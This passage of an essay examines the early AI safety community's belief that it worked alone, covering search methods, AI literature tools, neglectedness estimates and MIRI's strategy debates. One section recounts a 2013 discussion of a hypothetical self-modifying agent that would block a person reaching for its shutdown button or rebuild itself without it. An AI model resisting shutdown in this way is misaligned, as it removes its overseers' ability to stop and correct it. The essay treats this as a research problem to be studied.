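Motives are also hard to observe. Technical papers usually describe the immediate application, such as flying an aircraft or filtering email, whatever else the author may worry about. Someone who sorts papers by motive will often have to rely on phrases like "existential risk", which makes the sorting another search in the community's own words. Better search software cannot correct this, because the searcher has already decided that the other papers don't count.

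A search in one language can miss relevant work published in another. Economists generally credit Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz with the first proof of market stability by Lyapunov's method, published in 1959. But Takuma Yasui and Michio Morishima, writing in Japanese, had used Lyapunov functions as early as the late 1940s. An economist who read only English could have followed every reference and asked every colleague without learning of their work.

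There is less evidence that language barriers hid relevant work from the early AI safety community. Ng and Russell, Gordon, and Weld and Etzioni all published in English, so the community could have read them. But people who read English probably compiled the known examples of overlooked work, and they would have missed anything in Russian or Chinese for the same reason the community did.

### Estimating how much nobody has found

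The overlap between two searches can indicate how much both missed. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Suppose one search finds 40 groups working on a problem, another finds 60, and 8 groups appear in both. The first search found 8 of the second search's 60 groups, or about 13%. If those 60 are typical, the first search also found about 13% of all the groups that exist. Writing *N* for the total,

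40 / N = 8 / 60

N = 40 × 60 / 8 = 300

The two searches found 92 different groups (40 + 60 − 8), so about 208 remain unknown. The estimated total is rough because it depends so much on the overlap of 8 groups. An overlap of 5 would have given a total of 480, and an overlap of 12 would have given 200.

The calculation also assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a group found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. Searches that use the same contacts violate this assumption. Suppose 60 of the 300 groups are well connected and the other 240 are isolated, and both searches begin by asking the same circle of people.

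| | Groups that exist | First search finds | Second search finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Isolated | 240 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 300 | 40 | 60 | 21 |

The searches still find 40 and 60 groups, but now 21 appear in both. The formula gives 40 × 60 / 21, or about 114 groups, when there are really 300. The overlap is large because both searches reached the same well-connected groups, so it doesn't show that few groups remain to be found.

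Two of Hilton's three estimates of the number of AI safety researchers started from lists of organisations the community already knew. If the two lists shared most of their names, the overlap would be weak evidence about control engineers, whom neither list was likely to include.

Capture-recapture can also overestimate the number of groups. If one person searches only aerospace journals and another searches only LessWrong, they may find no groups in common, even if each finds nearly every group there. The formula would then imply an infinite number of groups. The two people should search the same sources in different ways and agree beforehand on what counts as a group.

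### Testing the belief that nobody else is there

Someone whose search finds nothing can test it on work they already know about. If a query about how machines could learn human values doesn't return Ng and Russell's paper, the lack of other results is very weak evidence that no other work exists. Passing the test is only mildly reassuring, because the papers people already know about are usually the easiest to find.

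Researchers can also adapt Blair and Maron's sampling. Suppose a conference published 1,000 papers and a keyword search found three relevant ones. A researcher could read 100 of the abstracts, chosen at random. If two are relevant, the conference probably has about 20 relevant papers. The true number could be anywhere from a few to about 70, but even this rough estimate would show that the search may have missed most of them. If relevant papers are much rarer, the researcher will have to do as Blair and Maron did and sample where they look most likely to be, such as in the most promising sessions.

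Searching for a failure, as Amodei and colleagues did, is often better than searching for a field. A searcher can also ask who would lose money if the problem went unsolved. In 2005, these would have included aircraft makers and railways for systems that exceed safe limits, and every company with a spam filter for systems that an opponent can fool.

Writing down in advance what would count as parallel work also helps. In 2013 Yudkowsky had no chance to do this before Steinhardt told him about inverse reinforcement learning, and he objected only afterwards that the road types were predefined. The objection was good, but someone who chooses the criteria after seeing the work can always find a difference. Steinhardt's example would have counted if Yudkowsky had first asked for a program that infers goals from behaviour, but not if he had asked for one that also forms its own concepts.

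Finally, researchers can report how they searched along with what they found. If they write "We searched these three conferences for these terms, asked a control engineer and found two papers" instead of "Nobody works on this", a reader can suggest a fourth conference. Users of the Erdős problem list already report searches that found nothing.

### Whether AI tools find work under other names

AI tools could in principle solve much of the vocabulary problem. Semantic search represents each text as a list of numbers and compares texts by meaning, so a query can find a paper that uses different words. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such tools, says that a good searcher has to anticipate changes in terminology and judge whether ideas are related, which keyword matching can't reliably do. GPT-5 did both when it connected one of Erdős's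 problems with a paper that stated the result in different terms.

Some earlier tools still relied on keywords. One of them, AI Scientist, proposed research ideas and checked whether they were new by querying a database of papers. According to *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), independent evaluators found that it could classify micro-batching, a standard way of training neural networks on a few examples at a time, as novel.

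Newer systems, often called deep research agents, run many searches and read the results, but in tests they still miss many relevant papers. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers seven agents found with those experts had cited in surveys of the same topics. The best agent found 20.92% of the cited papers. The best of three newer agents found 25.14%, mostly because the newer agents listed more papers, including more irrelevant ones.

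A narrower task gave better results. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven agents on finding experimental papers from before 2005 on how a heart protein binds calcium. Experts had already collected 19 such references. The best agent found only about half of them, and GPT-5.5 found 38.9%. Five of the seven agents invented no references, so the main weakness was failing to find papers.

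*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a tool can find work a researcher would not have thought to look for. It asked agents to retrieve the papers that inspired a new piece of research. About half of these papers did not appear in any of an agent's searches. In one example traced in detail, the agents' follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed papers, much as the paralegals lost documents by adding words. The agents did find other inspiring papers but left many of them out of their top results. When they ranked one highly, though, they usually explained its relevance in the same way as the researchers it had inspired.

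Someone testing an "only us" belief also needs to run searches that exclude some work, such as "work on keeping an AI's goals stable by people outside AI safety". Agents are particularly bad at this. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), they generally did better than older search methods, but they often found few of the right papers when a query specified what to exclude.

How many relevant studies the search tool Elicit finds depends heavily on the subject. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* found that Elicit retrieved on average 37.9% of the studies in four reviews, compared with 93.5% for the reviewers' own searches, though it also found some relevant studies that those searches had missed. Elicit's developer now reports that a single semantic search retrieves 95% of the included studies across 888 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of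 medical treatments. This is a large improvement if the two tests are comparable. But most trials of treatments are in a few databases and use standard terms, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how well Elicit searches across fields.

Nearly all of these tests compare a tool's results with papers that people had already chosen. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) shows why this is a poor standard. Authors often cite papers for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as to credit software, so a tool may score lower for leaving those out. More importantly here, a tool that found a relevant paper the authors had never heard of in another field would get no credit for it, and the find might lower its precision score. The tests therefore can't show how often AI tools find relevant papers that everyone else has missed.

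*OpenNovelty* (2026) proposes a better standard, built from cases in which a reviewer rejected a novelty claim by pointing to a specific earlier paper. It also proposes including replies in which authors admit that they overlooked something. These are real instances of the *not found* error, but only those that a reviewer caught.

Two techniques look promising. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* found that plain keyword queries retrieved about a tenth as much of the relevant literature as a system that reads a whole paper and repeatedly follows references. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) is designed to handle names that change over time, which its developers blame for many of the papers that standard tools miss. It combines an ordinary database of papers with a record of how techniques have developed, and it scored higher for coverage than the systems they compared it with.

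Researchers should therefore use these tools and take the papers they find seriously, but should not treat an empty result as evidence that a field is empty. A single paper found by an AI can refute "nobody works on this" once a person has read it, but an empty result from a tool that misses half of the known papers barely supports the claim, especially if the researcher wrote the query in one community's vocabulary.

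### Seeing predecessors everywhere

People who distrust empty searches can make the opposite mistake of reading an idea into earlier work that does not contain it. Merton called this adumbrationism. After a discovery, old texts that use similar words start to look like early versions of it. For instance, the economist Frank Hahn said that Paul Samuelson had been "within a hair's breadth" of using Lyapunov's method in a 1947 book. Hahn may have been right, but Samuelson still had not used the method.

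Loose descriptions make it easy to mistake unrelated work for earlier work on the same problem. Lyapunov studied whether a moving system settles down, and Yudkowsky asked whether an AI's goals remain the same when it changes its own code. Both questions are about stability, but Lyapunov's theorem does not tell an AI how to judge a proposed change to its goals, so it would be silly to call him a founder of Friendly AI. It would be equally silly to say that anyone who wrote about obedient robots was working on AI alignment.

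The economist Don Patinkin needed a rule for such cases when he examined claims that others had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*. In *Anticipations of the General Theory?*, he rejected the claims made for the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and for a group in Stockholm. He argued that they had mostly studied different problems, and that when they did study a similar one, it was not part of their central message.

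This rule is a useful guard against finding Keynes in every passing remark about unemployment. But *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that Patinkin's emphasis on a work's central message neglects what sociologists had already established about how knowledge develops. The rule can also exclude too much. It would exclude the comment that completely settled Erdős's Problem 1043, which was a brief aside between two theorems in the 1961 paper.

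Patinkin was deciding who deserved credit. A researcher who wants to know whether anyone has already worked on a problem can instead ask what a reader could have done with the earlier work. With Obermayer and Muckler's report, a reader in 1965 could have calculated how much an operator cared about error compared with effort. With Gordon's, a reader in 2000 could have checked an agent after it changed its plan. Someone who read only that robots should never harm people would still have had to work out what counts as harm and how to make a robot avoid it.

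## What the belief did to strategy

Someone who thinks nobody else is working on a problem has reason to work on it, and to start without waiting for help. The early AI safety community made at least four choices that fit this reasoning: how it ranked causes, who it thought should build a safe AI, where it began its research, and where it trained people and published. Something else might explain each of these choices better.

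### What one more researcher is worth

A common assumption about diminishing returns is that progress grows with the logarithm of effort. If *N* people work on a problem,

progress = k ln N

where *k* reflects how important the problem is and how readily it yields to work. Each doubling of the field then brings the same amount of progress, so going from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. One more person adds about

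k / N

Suppose a prospective researcher counts 100 people in the field and expects to add *k*/100. The count leaves out 90,000 academics who work on AI. If 2% of them do relevant work, and each of those is worth a fifth of a dedicated researcher, they add

90,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 360

The field is then equivalent to 460 people, so the newcomer adds *k*/460, which is 4.6 times less than expected. The numbers are illustrative, and the 2% and the fifth are as uncertain here as in Leech's model.

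The formula fails if literally nobody is working on the problem, because *k*/*N* grows without limit as *N* approaches zero. A field's first researcher may well achieve less than its tenth, because the first has no one to learn from or to catch mistakes. So the arithmetic is least reliable for the years around 2000, when the community was forming its belief.

It also treats all the work as one pool. Suppose the problem has two equally important parts, robustness and keeping an AI's goals stable, with 50 of the 100 counted researchers on each, and that all the academics' work is on robustness. A newcomer to robustness then adds *k*/410, about an eighth of the *k*/50 calculated from the count, while a newcomer to goal stability still adds *k*/50. The undercount is then a strong reason to choose goal stability over robustness, but no reason to leave AI safety.

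### Cause rankings and career advice

In a comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted Leech's central point but questioned how much it changed. He replied that people in neighbouring fields also help with most of the other causes 80,000 Hours recommends. The correction lowers AI safety in the ranking only if AI safety gets more of this indirect help than other causes do.

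Todd thought the effect should be larger for causes that look very small. Suppose climate change has 100,000 counted workers and the equivalent of 50,000 uncounted ones. Before any correction, AI safety is a thousand times smaller, with 100 workers. After the correction, the two fields have the equivalent of 150,000 and 460 workers, a ratio of about 326. AI safety loses about two thirds of its advantage in neglectedness but remains far ahead of climate change. Compared with another very small cause, such as research into which global problems deserve priority, it may lose none of its advantage. Another commenter found it odd to say that animal welfare is not neglected just because many academics study animals.

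Leech agreed that a uniform correction would not change the ranking, but he thought the absolute level mattered too. He said people planning their work need to know, "is a giant wave of thousands of smart people going to come?" If so, they might do best to write clear problem statements for the newcomers, or to work on what newcomers will probably ignore.

Of the four choices, the belief could influence this one most directly, because neglectedness is an explicit input to the ranking. Leech wrote that figures like "fewer than 100 people" had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. When he decided that the figures were too low, he still thought the cause's priority would probably not change, because the field was tiny compared with the investment in making AI more capable.

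The ranking may have depended more on the stakes. If an AI catastrophe would deprive humanity of its whole future, *k* is so large that dividing by 4.6 hardly matters. Holly Elmore, one of 17 people interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 for FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety*, suspected that people had developed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our choices, "basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause". That accusation about motives is hard to check. But the undercount probably misled people about what to do in AI safety more than it drew them into the field. A control engineer who believed that no existing field had anything to offer might have retrained in mathematical logic when applying what she already knew would have been more useful.

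### MIRI's plan to do the work itself

At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky began by asking what MIRI was working on and why. Yudkowsky answered, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, that civilisation "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own". He didn't particularly expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". The strategy was to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems and find the money to pay them.

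Muehlhauser gave the belief less weight. He had moved MIRI from strategy research to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because "we need to start making technical progress since no one else will", but he said he had done so largely for other reasons. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build the systems, and he found that technical problems attracted more capable people and more attention from academics. Other organisations had also taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on strategy, community-building and training in rationality, and leaving that work to them was a sensible use of neglectedness.

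Both men were describing the present but also making a forecast, which is harder to refute. Steinhardt could point to people inferring a driver's goals, but nobody could prove that someone would take on the rest of the problem in the next 30 years. Yudkowsky was less committed to the claim about the present. He said that if the US National Security Agency turned out to have a Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's, he would conclude that his "basic observation" that people weren't working on this was wrong.

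He also said that if he had seen a gradual commercial path to coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for what a self-improving AI should value, he would have set that problem aside and expected companies to work it out. This is fairly good evidence that the belief mattered, because he named something he would have done differently without it. But he then said he had more or less set the problem aside already because it was too difficult, which weakens the evidence.

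The plan also came from Yudkowsky's view of how a safe AI has to be built. He had never had much hope of bringing results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now" and making its machine safe, because he thought the project would have to have worked with great care from the start. Anyone who believes this has reason to build the machine, or to join a like-minded group that will, even if many outsiders are publishing useful theorems. Steinhardt saw "more of a sliding scale", where the more safety research exists, the later a project can add it. That made parallel work in other fields valuable to everyone, whereas Yudkowsky's view implied that most of it would come too late to be of use, even if it was good.

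The desire for secrecy also discouraged working with outsiders. Yudkowsky thought that about 90% of the work on a Friendly AI would be building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing that work could help careless people build a dangerous one. Muehlhauser believed that much of the disagreement at the meeting was about this risk rather than about whether to talk to academics. Learning that thousands of outsiders were working on the problem would not have removed the worry, and might have made it worse.

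The difficulty of the problem only partly explains the choice of strategy, because people who agreed that it was immensely hard drew opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky said he had started out assuming this, and so had never trusted his own first ideas. Karnofsky inferred that the problem was too big for MIRI and needed to become a field like string theory, with a decentralised community of brilliant academics.

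Yudkowsky's step from "this is very hard" to "we must do it ourselves" depended on a low opinion of what academics would contribute. According to a summary of the disagreements that all the participants approved (MIRI 2014), he held that many different problems in academia added up to a "near-total absence" of even attempted research on Friendly AI. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked what he called cause neutrality, the habit of choosing a problem because it matters most. He expected them to be good at Friendly AI research if somebody could interest them in it for any other reason.

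Yudkowsky's main evidence was that people who proposed designs for a Friendly AI didn't then try to break them, as a computer security expert would. Amodei objected that this was circular. Friendly AI was not yet a developed field with dozens of good people in it, so it couldn't show how academics perform once they take a subject seriously. Karnofsky added that newcomers often say foolish things about a subject until it gains some standing. Amodei's objection is a good one, because Yudkowsky was treating the lack of serious academic work as evidence that academics couldn't help, while also explaining that lack by their inability.

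### Starting from first principles

MIRI chose its own research problems and worked on them largely with its own tools. Steinhardt told Yudkowsky there were entire fields of academia he wasn't engaging with, and that each probably contained at least one good idea. Yudkowsky replied "Maybe?" and said it was hard enough to do useful work on Friendly AI on purpose, "let alone by accident", though he was sure parts of mathematics held useful concepts he hadn't found.

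Late in the meeting they tried out this disagreement on an example. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent that keeps a working shutdown button, and Steinhardt said he would be somewhat surprised if known techniques didn't solve it. They went through several versions:

1. Steinhardt proposed a program that runs any algorithm but stops within 1,000 steps if a certain input becomes 1. This is easy, but Yudkowsky said it was a property of the machine the mind runs on. An agent with goals would build itself a new machine without the button.
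2. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that achieves as much as it can, subject to the rule that it always shuts down when the signal comes. He was certain that researchers in program verification had solved minor variations on the basic problem, but not confident that they had solved it for an agent of this kind.
3. Yudkowsky pointed out that this agent would put its own hand in the way when it saw a person reaching for the button. It obeys the rule about the signal, and it prevents the signal from being sent. Steinhardt agreed.

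Within a few minutes, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had reached a third version of the problem, which existing work did not cover. Steinhardt still doubted that it was the right problem to work on yet, because he thought it depended on others, such as how to describe an agent that is part of its own surroundings. Yudkowsky was right that the hard part was open, but he isolated it with help from someone who knew the neighbouring field and could rule out the easy parts. MIRI could have done the same for every problem on its list.

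MIRI shaped at least part of its programme to attract other researchers, which fits poorly with the story of isolation. Its best-known problem at the time, the Löbian obstacle, concerns how a machine can trust the proofs of its successor. Yudkowsky said it might turn out not to be an obstacle to real AI, but he valued it because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on. He found such problems extremely hard to extract. According to MIRI's summary, he thought the institute would have to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand the rest to anyone. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description would be enough, because academics are trained to make problems precise.

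Evan Hubinger offered another explanation in *Big Picture AI Safety*. When MIRI did most of its theoretical work, nobody had a highly capable general-purpose model to experiment on, so theory was the best available option. This defence works for questions about machines that rewrite themselves, but less well for questions about learning what people want, since researchers were training programs on human ratings by 2009. Nobody from MIRI took part in the interviews.

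### Training, funding and publishing outside universities

By late 2025, people worried about existential risk from AI had what amounted to their own research world. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how it works. A newcomer can train in a programme such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism provides most of the money for such programmes. The newcomer can then join a non-profit and publish on LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum. To join the forum, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

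David Krueger, a university researcher who works on alignment, asked people outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. In a 2023 post, which Transformer quotes, he listed three common answers:

1. They already work with everyone they would want to discuss the research with.
2. They have never learned to write a machine learning paper.
3. They have other things to do, and no one is keen to take it on.

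Only the first reason depends on a belief about who else is in the field, and that belief is narrower than "nobody else is working on this". A person could give that reason while knowing of a hundred outsiders and not wanting to talk to any of them. The other two reasons concern skill and time, and would have kept people away from conferences however large they thought the field was.

Commenters on Krueger's post, *Publish or perish*, debated why researchers weren't publishing. Krueger had suggested, cynically by his own description, that unpublished work has a "moat" around it, which forces newcomers to go through the people already in the area and keeps stronger competitors away. One commenter found a simpler explanation more plausible: either papers weren't worth the effort, or people exaggerated the effort because they found formatting and peer review tedious. Another worried that it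 is easy to believe you are making progress when reviewers would quickly dismiss the work as "duplicative of work you're unaware of".

That comment describes how the arrangement could sustain the belief, even if the belief did not cause the arrangement. A referee from another field is one of the few people who would both know about an older paper and have a duty to tell the author about it. Authors who publish only among friends lose this check, and what they read next comes from the same friends. Someone who then measures the field by counting its organisations will find the ones the community set up.

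Academics' attitudes are a serious rival explanation for how the separation began. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Yudkowsky described having met something similar at MIT, where a conversation about the mathematics of self-modification soon turned to why anyone would want an AI's goals to stay fixed. He also said that much of his strategy came from the experience of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology research: "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work."

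Neither the hostility nor the isolation was uniform. Muehlhauser protested in 2013 that he saw engaging academia as a large part of his job. Steinhardt thought the dispute was about which academics to approach and how to use them. MIRI had been courting mathematicians, and Karnofsky wanted it to spend more time with people who worked on AI. MIRI's preference for mathematicians made sense if it believed that nobody had relevant results, because it would then need raw ability more than knowledge of a particular literature. This explanation is an inference, since nobody at the meeting gave it.

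Short timelines, meaning the expectation that very capable AI will arrive soon, explain the later choices better than the early ones. In 2013 Yudkowsky was talking about projects 30 years away, which left plenty of time to write papers. By the 2020s many people expected to have much less time. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years when "we need it in 10". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that a person who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time for writing. But the same expectation can also be a reason to publicize the work. A commenter on *Publish or perish* recalled that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and thought that moment had come because time had run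 out.

### What a belief in being alone was good for

Steinhardt thought people had plenty of commercial reason to work out how an AI can learn its goals, and someone who fully accepts this can reasonably leave the problem to them. Yudkowsky did not accept it, and he spent years writing about a subject that brought him little respect from academics. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers say those writings led them into the field. Leech saw that correcting the belief too loudly could discourage investment, and he asked people like himself not to announce victory "naively".

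A small group that ignores universities can also move fast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in most other fields. Several people in *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that a subject without settled methods needs a tight-knit group that talks constantly, and that academics have an incentive to choose work they can finish and publish. Their best example was Chris Olah's work on the insides of neural networks, which he did at companies. Another commenter answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions.

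Eight of the 17 interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* said that AI safety had been too insular, and two of those eight wanted more contact with academia. Others may have agreed, since the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone.

It is doubtful that much of the benefit depended on the belief being false. As far as anyone has shown, it was true in 2005 that hardly anyone was asking whether a machine that rewrites itself would keep its goals, and that was a good enough reason to start an institute. A founder who claimed only that could have felt the same urgency and still written to the control engineers.

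### The turn towards academia around 2015

In January 2014 Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser on how to approach other researchers. He thought MIRI's main difficulty was cultural distance and poor communication, more than the number of unfamiliar steps in its argument. According to MIRI's notes, he would motivate AI safety by talking about the harm that badly engineered systems do and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, and said that some people weren't excited about it.

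A year later the Future of Life Institute adopted much the same approach. Its open letter of January 2015 called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and a longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, set out what that research might be. The survey opens with the successes of AI and goes on to autonomous vehicles, trading systems and weapons before it reaches superintelligence. It sorts the technical work under four questions:

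| Heading | Question |
|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? |
| Security | How can I prevent unauthorised access? |
| Control | I built the system wrong, so can I fix it? |

The survey then uses the same four headings for the long term. It puts keeping an AI's goals stable under validity, and getting it to accept correction under control. A verification researcher could therefore start from familiar work, such as the seL4 proof, and find problems that MIRI cared about under the same heading. The survey thanks MIRI for its technical agenda and cites Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper. It also asks applicants not to be put off if their topic is missing, which was sensible because its writers couldn't know what they had overlooked.

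The survey treats the older fields as relevant to the new problems, but not as having solved them. It calls adaptive control theory and the verification of robots "highly relevant", but points out that traditional software runs on a known machine, whereas an AI acts in surroundings its designers only partly understand. This is a case of *found but discounted* in which the survey gives its reason and still grants the older work considerable weight.

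MIRI moved in the same direction. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that the biggest change under him would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He added that Muehlhauser would probably have done the same, and that he now had many opportunities that Muehlhauser had lacked a year earlier. In 2016 Stuart Russell founded a centre for research on AI and human values at Berkeley, and Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

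Judging by the timing, the community's distance from universities before 2015 probably owed more to mutual distrust than to a miscount of the people working on AI safety. People were still saying that almost nobody worked on it in 2016, when Bostrom made his comparison to the office buildings, and in 2017, when the figure given was "fewer than 100". But the community had already turned towards universities, so the belief alone cannot explain the change in strategy. Academics had begun to respond differently after *Superintelligence* and the grants made the subject more respectable.

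The plan to solve the problem in-house lasted longer. MIRI did not turn from technical research to policy and public outreach until 2024, when it did so because it thought time was too short. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, a reader who welcomed the change agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem fast enough and that the alternative was to slow AI down. This argument did not include any discovery that outsiders had been doing the work all along.

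### Neglectedness in 2025 and 2026

The overall claim is now much harder to make. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. That is over $100 million a year from one donor, more than ten times the total Farquhar reported for the whole field in 2017. If the logarithmic rule holds for money, an extra dollar now buys less than a tenth of what it bought then. But the two figures don't cover exactly the same things, and *k* may also have grown, because AI systems have become far more capable and there are real ones to study.

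Part of the wave that Leech asked about has also arrived. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. The separate institutions now feed into the ordinary ones. A reader commenting on the Transformer article wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference. The same reader said that a £15 million grant round from the UK's AI Security Institute could fund only half of the projects the institute wanted to support. If so, money was still scarce relative to good proposals, which is better evidence of the value of an extra pound than any count of researchers.

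People who still argue from neglectedness increasingly apply the argument to one part of the problem. An early version came from the commenter on Leech's post who was installing AI in radiology clinics. The commenter thought that work on making present-day models reliable was no longer neglected, and complained that effective altruist money was moving into it while hardly anyone was trying to work out the mechanisms inside a neural network.

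That second judgement went out of date within a few years. Mechanistic interpretability became so popular that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on it. In a field this small and closely connected, a few funders can quickly fill an empty area, so advice to enter it may be wrong by the time a student finishes training.

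The same arithmetic applies to parts of a problem, except that each part has its own *k*. Suppose 200 people work on one approach and 10 on another. A newcomer adds more to the second only if its *k* is more than a twentieth of the first's. That *k* may be lower, because the 200 may have looked at the second approach and judged it hopeless. A low count could mean that people have overlooked the approach or that they have examined it and left.

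The claim that few people work on a problem is also easier to make true by definition when it covers only part of the problem, and *k*/*N* looks enormous once the part is narrow enough. Counting the people who work on a narrow topic takes at least as careful a search as counting those in a whole field, since the few who matter may be in another department and call the topic something else. A researcher who says that only ten people work on the shutdown problem should be able to say, as Steinhardt and Yudkowsky could after a few minutes, which version of it researchers in program verification have already solved.
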